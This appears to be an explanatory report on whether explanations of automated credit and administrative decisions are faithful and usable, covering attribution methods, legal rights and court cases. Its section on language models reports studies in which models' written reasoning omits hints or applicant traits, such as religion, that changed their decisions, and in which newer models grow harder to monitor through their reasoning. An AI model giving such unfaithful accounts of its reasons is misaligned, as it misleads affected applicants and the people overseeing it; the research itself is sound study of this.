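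Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When they thought a SHAP explanation disagreed with one from another method, they chose the SHAP explanation about two thirds of the time. This is worrying for refusal letters, because a lender may choose a method based on which one its staff have heard of.

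### What an attribution can't tell you about a raise

An applicant who sees "income: −6" will probably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this doesn't follow. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

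The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around the person's value and that some of the baseline lies outside that range. It further assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near that value and, elsewhere, to follow straight lines that change direction. Neural networks of a reasonable size can do this.

A small example shows why the result holds. Suppose a model adds up a curve for each input, and the baseline is a single approved person with an income of 44 thousand. The attribution for income is then the height of the income curve at 38 minus its height at 44. It contains no information about the shape of the curve in between. Here are three possible curves, in points:

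| Income in thousands | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| 38 (the applicant) | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 40 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| 44 (the baseline) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Attribution for income | −6 | −6 | −2 |
| Effect of a raise from 38 to 40 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Curves A and B produce the same attribution, but a raise of 2 thousand helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Curves A and C are identical near the applicant but produce different attributions because they differ at 44. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant.

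The paper considers someone who uses only the attribution to guess whether a raise would help. Their lowest chance of being right among models where it helps, plus their lowest chance among models where it hurts, can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that total, with a 0.5 chance in each case.

This result describes the worst case, and attributions might work much better on a bank's model. The researchers therefore tested neural networks trained on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, probably because they measure how the model behaves for inputs close to the person's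 own. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

The theorem doesn't rule out every reliable method. Attribution methods recover a linear model such as the loan formula exactly. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change to an input, and anyone who can run the model can test larger changes directly. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a model responds to any of ten inputs. The test would never give a false positive and would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

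Lenders can also rule out curve B by requiring that more income never lowers a score, as the Wells Fargo researchers did when they imposed a similar rule on missed payments. But the income curve could still be flat from 36 to 40 thousand and then rise. The attribution would again be −6, and a small raise would not change the score. A Shapley value can therefore correctly describe how the applicant differs from the baseline and still be a poor guide to what they should do next.

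### Equally good models with different reasons

Another impossibility result concerns inputs that tend to go together. Suppose people who pay their credit cards late usually pay their mortgages late as well. Two models may then predict defaults equally well, one relying more on card payments and the other more on mortgage payments. A faithful ranking has to put card payments first for one model and mortgage payments first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both models is therefore wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short general proof of this, which was also checked by computer.

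The result matters to lenders because they retrain their models. A lender might refuse an applicant in March for late card payments and in June for late mortgage payments, although the applicant's record and the model's accuracy haven't changed. Both refusal letters could be faithful to the model in use at the time. Giving the reason as "late payments" would avoid the contradiction but tell the applicant less about which record to check.

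Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained two different types of model on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but for a patient on whom they agreed, their SHAP explanations differed. That could simply mean that the models reached the same answer in different ways. A second example, from breast cancer data, is harder to excuse. The SHAP explanations for a model that was 96% accurate looked much like those for the same type of model trained on random labels. The second model had learned nothing about cancer, and a reader could not have used the explanations to tell it from the good one.

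### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether explanations can show that a decision was wrong by the lender's own standard. For example, a bank that lends to people who are likely enough to repay would be wrong to reject an applicant who is. The answer matters in law because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes, some scholars derive the right to explanation from the right to contest a decision.

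People usually look for a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. LIME might report that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which sounds absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if common sense is right and LIME's approximation is close enough, this shows only that the model's estimates are inaccurate for somebody similar to the applicant, and the estimate for the applicant may still be accurate. The same goes for Anchors and for counterfactuals. If a counterfactual shows a nearly identical person getting the loan, the bank may have been wrong to approve that person and right to refuse the applicant. They think one version of Shapley values is weaker still, because it depends heavily on how the model treats people very unlike the applicant.

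Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting values, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong. So there was at least a 30% chance that the procedure would produce a model that got this applicant wrong.
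- **Incorrect data.** If the missed payment never happened, the bank should have lent the money. To find this out, applicants need to see their data and test corrected values on the model.
- **Facts the model never considered.** A student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a borrower might have a signed contract for a better job.

They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. None of this evidence requires an attribution. But when there are hundreds of inputs, an attribution could help someone decide which figures to check first.

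### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Developers who use attributions to debug their own model want them to be accurate. A bank explaining a refusal has different interests, because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank. Bordt and colleagues call this situation adversarial and argue that post-hoc explanations don't serve the law's purposes there.

They don't assume that anyone lies. A complex model's decision, they say, has many reasonable summaries and no single true reason against which to check an explanation. The bank chooses among these summaries when it picks an explanation method, its settings and the reference data. It also chooses the model, and models of similar accuracy can produce different explanations. In the loan example, a bank that didn't want to defend its points for length of residence could compare applicants with people it had approved.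 Length of residence would then fall from first place to last, though every number would be correct. A provider willing to deceive can go further and make attributions look harmless whatever the model relies on.

An outside examiner could check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decision. But Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with enough access to do this properly might as well test the decisions directly. They see requiring interpretable or otherwise restricted models as the only solution if society doesn't want to give lenders this much discretion.

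These findings show that lenders can choose convenient explanations, but not how often they do. US lenders have a reason to be careful because a misleading letter can break the law. With a readable model, lenders could still choose the baseline, but outsiders could more easily spot a self-serving choice.

### Fixing the baseline and reporting the choices

Regulators could remove much of this discretion by setting the baseline themselves, for example as the average of everyone who passed by fewer than five points in the previous year. The lender then couldn't choose the comparison group after seeing the results. A fixed baseline wouldn't settle how to treat missing inputs, so the rule would have to cover that too.

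A less demanding reply is to make people report their choices. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and trace many disagreements to five of them:

| Choice | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for an input to be absent |
| Reference | With whom or what to compare the case |
| Path | Which route a gradient method takes from the baseline to the case |
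| Perturbation distribution | Which altered cases count as similar |
| Conservation rule | What quantity to pass back through a network's layers |

Their ten-item checklist, published in July 2026, is for research papers that report attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* offers practitioners and regulators a template for disclosing unstable rankings. A bank could include either in its technical file, where a regulator could ask why the bank chose one baseline over another, but few applicants would learn much from being told the value function.

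*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes explanations meant to be useful to applicants. Its sample card, based on old German credit data, advises a refused borrower to save 100 marks. The card adds that the advice also holds for larger savings, but only if the borrower doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the result. The paper also designs a card that shows doctors how stable SHAP scores are in medical diagnosis. To write these statements, the provider has to test the model on similar cases, so a card would expose erratic behaviour in the model. The applicant still has to trust that the provider ran the tests honestly.

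*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare staff from choosing between methods, but agreement is weak evidence of truth because two methods can share a mistake. Bordt and colleagues' lender would also benefit from having several methods support its preferred reason.

### What happened when researchers tested commercial tools

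The best evidence on credit comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the US nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. The researchers gave seven companies the same credit models and asked them to identify what drove the predictions. They also ran a set of free tools themselves. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, using data from a major credit bureau for 2009 to 2017.

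Nobody knew the true reasons for each prediction, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. If a tool identifies the right inputs for a refused applicant, other applicants with similar values for those inputs should usually be refused too. Improving the identified inputs should also lower the predicted risk of default more than improving randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the identified ones.

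Some tools passed these tests reliably. Others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even the random ones. The best tools did well on both simple and complex models, while the worst did poorly on both, and the gap between them was wider for complex models. No tool was best at every task. The study deliberately didn't name the best or worst companies. It stresses that how someone sets up a tool matters as well as whether it uses SHAP, LIME or something else. So a lender can't satisfy a regulator merely by saying it uses SHAP.

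The good tools also mostly agreed with one another. They sometimes differed on complex models because those models split one factor into several inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Most of the disagreement went away once the researchers grouped related inputs. This supports merging inputs before writing a refusal letter, and suggests that some of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured would matter less in such a letter.

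These results are compatible with the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP was close to guessing, because the two studies covered different tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues examined small changes to one input in either direction, while the lending study tested whether improving the inputs that a tool identified would lower the predicted risk. A tool can do well at the second task without being reliable at the first.

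Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that, without knowing the true reasons for the model's decisions, they could compare tools with one another and with random choices, but couldn't confirm that any tool had found the most important inputs. Beating random choices is a low standard for a tool used to write a letter that has to state the principal reasons. The credit bureau had also hidden the names of some inputs, so the researchers couldn't check whether the results would translate into accurate reason codes.

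### A test for one lender's system

A regulator could set a higher standard because it can run the lender's actual model. It would first have to specify the question, such as which four inputs account for most of the gap between a refused applicant and people who narrowly passed. It would then choose several hundred refused applicants itself and collect the reasons the lender gave them.

For each applicant, the regulator would change the four named inputs to the baseline's values, run the model and record how much of the gap closed. It could then compare that result with the result for whichever four inputs close the most of the gap. A computer can try all 4,845 sets of four from 20 inputs, but 300 inputs give about 331 million sets, so the regulator would do better to group related inputs first. If the lender's reasons nearly always closed almost as much of the gap as the best set, they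 would be true answers to the question the regulator had set. If another set often did much better, the lender's letters would be omitting something important.

The regulator should also have the lender retrain the model several times with different random starting values, and count how often the main reason changes for applicants whom every version refuses. If it changes often, the lender should give its reasons as broader groups of inputs, though the changes wouldn't prove that any letter was false. The regulator could also test the lender's tool on a scorecard whose points it knows. If the tool is given the right baseline and still can't recover −6, −10 and −4 from the loan formula, the lender shouldn't use it to explain a neural network.

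A lender that failed the main test might still be able to keep its model. It could base its letters on the results of the direct search, which answers the regulator's question without an attribution method.

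## Whether a language model's own stated reasons count as an explanation

A bank that uses a language model can ask the model for its reasons instead of using attribution methods. Suppose the bank gives a model an applicant's whole file, including payslips, bank statements and a covering letter, and asks whether to lend. The model recommends refusal and, on request, writes a paragraph citing a missed payment and a modest income. This paragraph is easier to read and more specific than most reason codes, but it may have little to do with what produced the recommendation.

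### Reasoning before the answer and a rationale after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the text so far, including its own output. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. Researchers call this written reasoning the chain of thought. Reasoning models produce a lot of it, which users often can't see.

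Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can shape the answer, but the loan applicant's file is still part of the input, so a detail in it can affect the answer directly or slant the reasoning without being mentioned there. A rationale written after the answer can't have affected it. The model generates that rationale from the file and the word "refuse", and if someone had replaced that word with "approve", it would probably have written a case for lending. The rationale may still match the computation that produced the answer, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does.

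*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation along with its decision may change the decision. The bank might then be explaining a different decision from the one its system would have made if asked for the decision alone.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

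In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on them. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned that influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left it out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was 79.4% when the answer supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% when the prompt claimed that the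 model had given the same answer before.

These figures don't show that models became more truthful between the two studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Judging the same cases with a different automated method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence, but both studies found many omissions.

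Applicants would normally see only the final answer, which discloses less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the two separately for words related to the hint. When the model had followed the hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The method is crude, because it counted words like "consistent" and "evaluation", which could appear in long reasoning by chance. Even so, none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a relevant word, compared with 93% of its reasoning texts.

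Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether instructions make models more likely to disclose hints. Across 11 models, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This rate includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with Young's. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate to only 21.8%, which could be chance. Ordering them to report any hints raised it to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. The order also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. A bank that orders its model to disclose every influence may therefore tell applicants about factors that played no part.

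### Influences that arrive with the file

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints. It was less common in reasoning models than in other models, but still occurred.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one respect and checked whether the decision changed. They found 52 unmentioned influences, counting an influence as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect but was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

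In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, and as outweighed by good creditworthiness when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a résumé test in which signals of race or gender changed 63 decisions and the reasoning never mentioned either.

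Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on where the information came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 downloadable models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool that retrieved documents. In every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the information came through the tool. It was also less likely to do so when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models but widened it in four. A bank whose model retrieves raw statements and emails would be using it under the conditions that produced the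 least disclosure.

The newest models may disclose even less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained readable and informative.

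### Stated reasons still carry some information

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do. One of 18 models answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

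Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 80%, the error rate would fall from 30% to 20%, a gain of 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of questions. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge.

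But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures, but it took them when the researchers swapped the genders.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. The explanations made predictions worse for one small model and didn't clearly help for another. Explanations may be fairly informative in ordinary cases but fail when an irrelevant influence decides the outcome, and a refused applicant can't tell which kind of case theirs is.

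An applicant told that their file lacks proof of employment would reasonably expect that supplying it might change the result. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested this kind of reason with quiz questions. Models named a fact missing from an option they had rejected, and Rastogi added a sentence supplying it. In one group of three models, the added sentence moved the choice towards the rejected option more than an irrelevant sentence did. A second group of three showed no clear effect.

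### Whose reasons are in the letter

Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's file, concludes that a missed payment and the applicant's income make the loan too risky, and asks a language model to draft the refusal letter. The reasons are the officer's, and the officer can defend them. It doesn't matter how the model chose its words, as long as the letter gives those reasons accurately.

Another officer glances at the model's recommendation and signs a letter containing the rationale that came with it. The letter reports the model's process, and the officer has no evidence that the report is true. The signature doesn't help much under the GDPR, because after *SCHUFA* what matters is how much the outcome depends on the automated output. US law requires the letter to give the factors the lender actually considered, so the bank would need to check the rationale as it would any other post-hoc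 explanation. A letter that omits a principal reason breaks the US rule even if everything in it is true. The hint experiments can't show how many such letters would be false, because the researchers chose the influences.

A bank could keep the two situations separate by having officers record their decision and reasons before they see the model's. This would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save. In the EU, Article 86 may also require the bank to explain what the model contributed.

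*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, an article on administrative decisions, argues that public bodies can sometimes meet their duty to give reasons with text from a language model. It stresses that officials should oversee these systems and be able to do so effectively. In *Part 2*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives general advice to choose a suitably explainable model and to use tools to extract explanations from less interpretable ones. A language model's own stated reasons would presumably need at least as much scrutiny as the output of those tools.

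A safer arrangement is to make the decision with a readable formula and use the language model only to put the result into words. Staff or software can then check the applicant's letter against the formula. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that even this kind of explanation can be faithful to the rules and still not help the applicant, for instance when it names only one of two rules they fail.

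### What further checks add and what they cost

The most useful check on a model's stated reason is to alter the file and run the model again. A model can give different answers to the same file, so the bank might run the original 100 times and a version without the missed payment another 100 times. If refusals fall from 90 to 20, the missed payment mattered. If the refusal letter gives income as the reason, but raising the income in the file leaves refusals at 90, the letter is probably wrong.

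Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,043 on their study, or $97 for each unmentioned influence they found. Each response to an altered application cost about 0.15 cents on average. At that price, testing ten facts in one applicant's file with 100 runs each would cost less than two dollars, though newer reasoning models would probably cost more. The test can detect a fact's influence only if someone thinks to alter that fact, and changing one fact at a time can miss the effects of combinations.

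Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation. A second language model deletes every piece of information that the explanation didn't credit, and the original model then decides again from what is left. In their test with planted hints, they compared how much each piece of information affected the answer with how often the explanation credited it. For two small models, the correlation between the two measures rose from 0.27 to 0.87 and from 0.34 to 0.92. The method takes only a few extra model runs. But if the first explanation overlooked something relevant, such as an applicant's second income, the final decision would ignore it too. A credited fact can also be a proxy for a deleted one, so deleting the applicant's ethnic origin wouldn't help much if their address history stayed in.

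Token-level attribution scores each token in the file by its effect on the probability of the word "refuse". Computing the scores by removing one token at a time takes thousands of runs for a long file. Gradients are an alternative, but a bank buying a commercial service usually lacks the access needed to compute them. If the model reasons before answering, many of the highest-scoring tokens may be in its own reasoning instead of the applicant's data. In Rastogi's experiment, the probability of an option and the model's written choice sometimes moved in opposite directions, so an attribution for the probability may not explain the decision the bank acts on.

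Logs of the prompt, retrieved documents, model version, settings and output are comparatively cheap to keep. The bank can use them to prove that a social media post was in the file, but not that it affected the decision. It can also use them for later tests, as long as the supplier still offers the same model version. Davies and Bearman note that developers may be reluctant to release raw reasoning because competitors could train models on it. The bank may therefore be unable to log the complete reasoning.

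### The comparison with human officials

Loan officers and civil servants don't always know why they made a decision, and some hide their reasons. The law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that human decision-making is also largely unknowable in some ways, and concludes that most decisions by generative AI can already be explained about as well as people expect human decisions to be. This conclusion seems fair for explanations of the process, since a bank can say which documents it used, which policy it applied and who reviewed the result.

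Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* argues that post-hoc explanations protect people less than contesting a human decision does, because the explanations may be inaccurate. Inaccuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since an official's reasons may be inaccurate too, but a tribunal can question the official about what they read and when, and can punish lies. Questioning a model afterwards only produces more text. When Mehta asked models whether they had noticed the hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time, but telling models to look for hints had also produced many false reports.

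A bank can also test a model in ways that it can't test a loan officer, who can't be made to forget an applicant's religion and decide the case again 100 times. With a model, the bank can remove the religion from the input and rerun the case that many times for very little money. It is therefore reasonable to expect the bank to check the model's stated reasons before putting them in a letter.

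## Whether the people affected can understand and use explanations

A bank that has checked every reason in a refusal letter still can't be sure the letter will help. Suppose the loan applicant with 44 points never missed a payment, and the letter reads "missed payments; length of residence". Studies of explanations measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **Understanding:** the applicant can work out what the model would do with a different file.
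- **Trust:** the applicant accepts the decision as fair.
- **Spotting an error:** the applicant realises that the bank's record of a missed payment is wrong.
- **Successful challenge:** the bank corrects the record and lends the money.

An explanation can achieve one of these without the others. An applicant who trusts the bank may never look for the mistake, and one who finds it may give up when nobody answers their emails. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as having enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. This is a useful minimum, but the bank can still refuse to revoke it.

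### Clearer models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with the help of a model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Both models gave the same predictions for every apartment in the test, so any difference between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented the model.

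People who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model, even though the model was more accurate than the participants. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these predictions than people who couldn't.

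The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage for them.

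These results weaken one argument for interpretable models. Rudin's loan officer can easily add back 10 points for a missed payment that was the bank's own mistake, but must first notice the mistake, and a readable formula may not help with that. A bank could have officers read the file before they see the score, or flag unusual entries for them. Applicants know whether they missed a payment without having to infer it from unusual entries, so the experiments may underestimate how well they would spot errors in their own data.

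### More confidence, but not better decisions

Experts misread explanations too. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two tools, SHAP and software for building additive models that people can read. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, so an applicant who receives such a chart is unlikely to understand it better.

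Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations improve the decisions of professional case reviewers in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews, about 100 each. They saw a model's score, sometimes with a chart of Shapley values and reasons in words, and decided whether the case was risky. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation.

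None of the eight made the reviewers more accurate, but they consistently made them more confident. With only 37 people, the study could have missed a small improvement. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, so they had little commercial reason to look for a negative result. They also found that standard computer tests of explanations, including tests of faithfulness, poorly predicted whether reviewers would find an explanation clear. A lender could therefore choose the most faithful attribution method and still confuse the people who use it.

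The Sozialministerium describes a more encouraging Australian study from 2023, in which explanations could make people's decisions faster and more accurate, but sometimes also made people more likely to defer to the machine. Deferring to a system that is usually right improves average accuracy, but it doesn't help an applicant whose case the system gets wrong.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a study in which people made loan decisions with AI assistance. Participants who received counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than those who received feature-based ones, although counterfactuals are supposed to be especially easy to understand. The p-value of 0.015 means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally clear, but it doesn't show how large the difference was.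 The participants were also deciding about other people's loans, so an applicant who needs to know about one refusal might find a counterfactual much easier to understand than they did, having to process a series of them.

In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge an imagined loan decision, and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations led people to rate the information as fairer, and a way to contest the decision led them to rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. These results are a good reason to offer an explanation and an appeal together, but the ratings are closest to a measure of trust, and no participant had actually lost a loan or had a record to correct.

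### Most people never ask

An explanation on request helps only people who know they can ask for one. *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (PPC Land, 2026) reports on an April 2025 survey of 1,480 residents, commissioned by the Dutch data protection authority. In the survey, 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, but 37% didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. The same share believed in a right the researchers had made up, the right "not to be treated by a computer".

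Of the people surveyed, 19% said an organisation had made a decision against them that it couldn't explain, though some of these decisions may not have involved software. Of this group of roughly 280 people, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% (about 14 people) contacted the regulator and 39% did nothing. Many of those who did nothing didn't know that they could complain, or where or how to do it. Only 15% of the people invited completed the survey, and they may well have been more interested in the subject than most, so the true level of awareness could be lower.

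In *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) found even less activity in an online survey of 835 people in the UK. More than half didn't know whether they had ever been subject to an automated decision. Only 10% had ever asked an organisation about its use of their data, though most of those were satisfied with the answer (7% of all respondents, against 3% who found it unhelpful). Because so many people don't know whether automated decisions have affected them, the duty to notify them matters at least as much as the quality of the explanation.

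A successful request can be very simple. PPC Land recounts a case documented by the Dutch authority, in which a man called Jason waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing. He asked for his data and discovered that software had excluded him early on because his income had been miscalculated.

### What organisations send back

Jason was lucky to get a useful answer. The Sozialministerium reviews a 2012–2015 study of access requests in ten European countries. In 71% of cases, organisations gave no information on automated decisions or gave it in a way that didn't comply with the law. The researchers had to take 21% of all their cases to a data protection authority. The study predates the GDPR, which brought much larger fines.

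Wulf and Seizov sent requests to 100 companies and organisations in Germany after the GDPR took effect. The replies ranged from 29 words to more than 19,000 and arrived after 23 days on average. About a third simply referred to the privacy policy. Wulf and Seizov judged 51% of the disclosures opaque or incomplete, and only 18% specific and transparent enough.

At most about a quarter of the companies reported making automated decisions, and a company that makes none has no such decision to explain, so it doesn't follow that 82% of them broke the law. Wulf and Seizov suspected that some of the companies had concealed their use of AI, but people outside the company, including the applicant, can't easily check, because a reply that denies any automation looks the same whether or not it is true.

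Public bodies can also be slow to respond. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, used freedom-of-information law to ask the ten largest Dutch municipalities for impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline. The requests concerned whole systems rather than individual decisions, but a municipality that can't produce an impact assessment on time will probably also struggle to explain why it refused someone a benefit.

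### Austria's attempt to make the right usable

Austria's Enlightenment 4.0 project, which ran from June 2024 to April 2025, tried to deal with these difficulties before Article 86 of the AI Act applied. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center in Vienna carried it out for the social affairs ministry. The institute held three workshops with businesses, consumer organisations and others, then wrote a manual for companies and another for consumers. The consumer manual covers what people can ask for and what to do if the answer is inadequate. The company manual is for the employees who receive these requests, because according to the project's report they often don't know how to handle them.

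The report concludes that an explanation under Article 86 should cover the main factors, including the input data, and how heavily the system weighted them. The explanation should also describe the system's processes and basic workings, but not its full code. Beyond these legal requirements, the report makes ethical recommendations, such as naming the people responsible and telling applicants how they can contest the decision.

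Each item is sensible, but a letter that includes them all could be hard to read. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the full formula with eight inputs did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only when they went back over their data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. Still, a company would do well to put the recorded data and how to dispute them on the first page, and the rest on later pages.

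The project ended with a pilot training course on the manuals. A further step would be to give the consumer manual to people who have just been refused something and see whether they get better answers than people without it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think the GDPR requires, also sets a high standard, under which an explanation would probably be inadequate unless it made clear both how the model works and why it reached the particular decision. Experts can say what the law demands, but refused applicants are much better placed to show whether a letter makes sense to them.

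### The Uber and Ola drivers

Wulf and Seizov summarise three connected disputes in which ride-hailing drivers tested these rights, all decided by the Amsterdam District Court in March 2021. Some Uber drivers wanted to know how the company's software matched them with passengers, but the court refused because it accepted that matching had no legal or similarly significant effect on them. Others had lost their contracts after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber's privacy statement indicated that such decisions were fully automated, but the company told the court that people were significantly involved, and the court believed it. Only drivers for Ola, a rival company, won an explanation of an automated decision. Ola's software had fined them for invalid rides without human involvement, and the court ordered the company to explain the logic behind the fines.

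In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of those rulings, deciding largely in the drivers' favour. It found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role in the fraud cases. The drivers had needed two years and a second court to establish whether a human had really made the decision. That has to be settled before any question about SHAP or counterfactuals, because the GDPR right depends on it.

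The large fine on Uber came from a separate complaint, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, made to the French data protection authority in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The fine is sometimes dated to October because the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October.

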